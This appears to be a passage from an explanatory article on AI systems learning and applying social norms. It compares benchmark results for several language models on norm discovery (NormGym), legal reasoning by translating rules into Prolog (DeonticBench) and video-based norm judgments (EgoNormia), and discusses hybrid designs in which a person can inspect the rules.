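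The red X supplies the evidence that was missing from the experiments of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, namely how a community reacts to an action. These are the results in familiar rooms, published in November 2026:

| | Completed the task without a violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, if told the norm | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% |

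The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores shows that its main problem was discovering the norm, since it mostly obeyed the norm once it knew it. The human figure slightly overstates how well people did, because it uses the best performance on each of 25 norms rather than the average.

The models learned mainly from their own violations, less from seeing others get a red X, and hardly at all from seeing others act without one. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol hypothesized that agents must not move within a distance of 6 from members of another group. It then observed 173 such moves that drew no penalty, but kept the hypothesis until it got a red X itself. By contrast, most of the human participants reported relying on watching others at least as much as on their own mistakes.

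Training on related norms raised a small model's success rate on new ones from 0% to at most 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from the other agents' behaviour. NormGym is also easier than a real community in some respects. Its norms never change, and agents don't have to work out what someone is disapproving of.

### Letting explicit rules give the verdict

Hybrid systems try to combine a language model's ability to read ordinary descriptions with rules that people can inspect. In the simplest design, the model turns a description of the scene into facts, and a separate program applies the rules. In the whisper example, the model might write that the owner is in a library, has a call open and whispered two words. If it also classifies the whisper as phone talk, the defeasible rules described earlier would return "permissible", because the permission for brief whispers has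 priority over the ban. Anyone can then read the facts, the rules and the derivation.

In *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), a model reads the text of a law or policy and the facts of a case, then translates both into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. A solver runs the program and returns the verdict. The benchmark covers US federal taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. Because the model is given the rules, the benchmark tests its ability to match rules to facts and draw inferences, rather than its knowledge of a community's norms.

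GPT-5.1 had these scores on the hardest cases:

| Task | Direct answer | Program, no examples | Program, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate the tax owed | 15.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 |
| Calculate baggage fees | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 |
| Decide whether a claim follows from tax law | 54.0 | 20.2 | 28.7 |
| Decide an immigration appeal | 71.5 | 65.9 | 61.4 |
| Answer a question on housing law | 18.4 | 41.2 | 46.8 |

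Scores for the two calculation tasks are the percentage of correct answers. Scores for the other tasks are out of 100 and give equal weight to "yes" and "no" cases. Most of these figures have a margin of error of 10 to 18 points, so the difference for immigration appeals may be due to chance.

Writing a program helped GPT-5.1 with both calculations, as expected, since a solver doesn't make arithmetic mistakes. On the tasks with a yes-or-no verdict, which are closer to norm judgments, it helped in some cases and hurt in others. Worked examples sometimes mattered more than the method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.2% on baggage fees when it answered directly, 5.7% when it wrote a program, and 85.8% when it wrote one after seeing examples. Since the direct answers had no examples, part of the apparent benefit of writing the rules as a program may come from the examples.

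Many of the programs ran without errors but gave the wrong answer because the model had mistranslated the law or the facts. Others didn't run, and Dou and colleagues count these as failures. In practice, such failures can be useful, because a system that returns no verdict can pass the case to a person. When the model answered directly instead of writing a program, it gave a wrong answer more often, though it failed to answer less often.

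Describing a scene in words before judging it can also lose information. Rezaei and colleagues tested this on EgoNormia by having Gemini 1.5 Flash write a description of each clip, which other models then used in place of the video. No explicit rules were involved, so the test isolates the effect of the description. These are the percentages with both the action and the justification right:

| Model | Nothing about the scene | Written description | Video |
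|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.2 | 14.7 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 | 21.0 | 39.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2 | 30.7 | 45.3 |
| o3-mini | 15.0 | 41.5 | Not tested |

Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better when it saw the video than when it had only its own descriptions, with which it did almost as badly as with no information. With the same descriptions, o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers, reached 41.5%, so the descriptions must have contained a good deal of information that the other models failed to use. All four models are now old, and newer ones may write better descriptions and use them better.

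A hybrid can also give the model examples and leave the verdict to it. Rezaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the answers to the five EgoNormia questions whose contexts were most similar to the new clip. Its score rose from 39.8% to 49.2%, while five random examples raised it only to 41.3%. The benefit therefore came mostly from choosing examples that fitted the context, which is a form of norm activation. A librarian could read and correct such a collection, although the model's answers might still not follow it.

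For a library, it seems best to keep the rules fixed and let the model supply only the facts. In DeonticBench, the model translates the law again for every case, so correcting one program doesn't improve the next. If the librarian checks the rules once, new errors can come only from the description of each new scene. The model would still have to decide whether two whispered words are "phone talk", but it would record that decision in a line the librarian can read, and a counts-as rule could settle the question for later cases.
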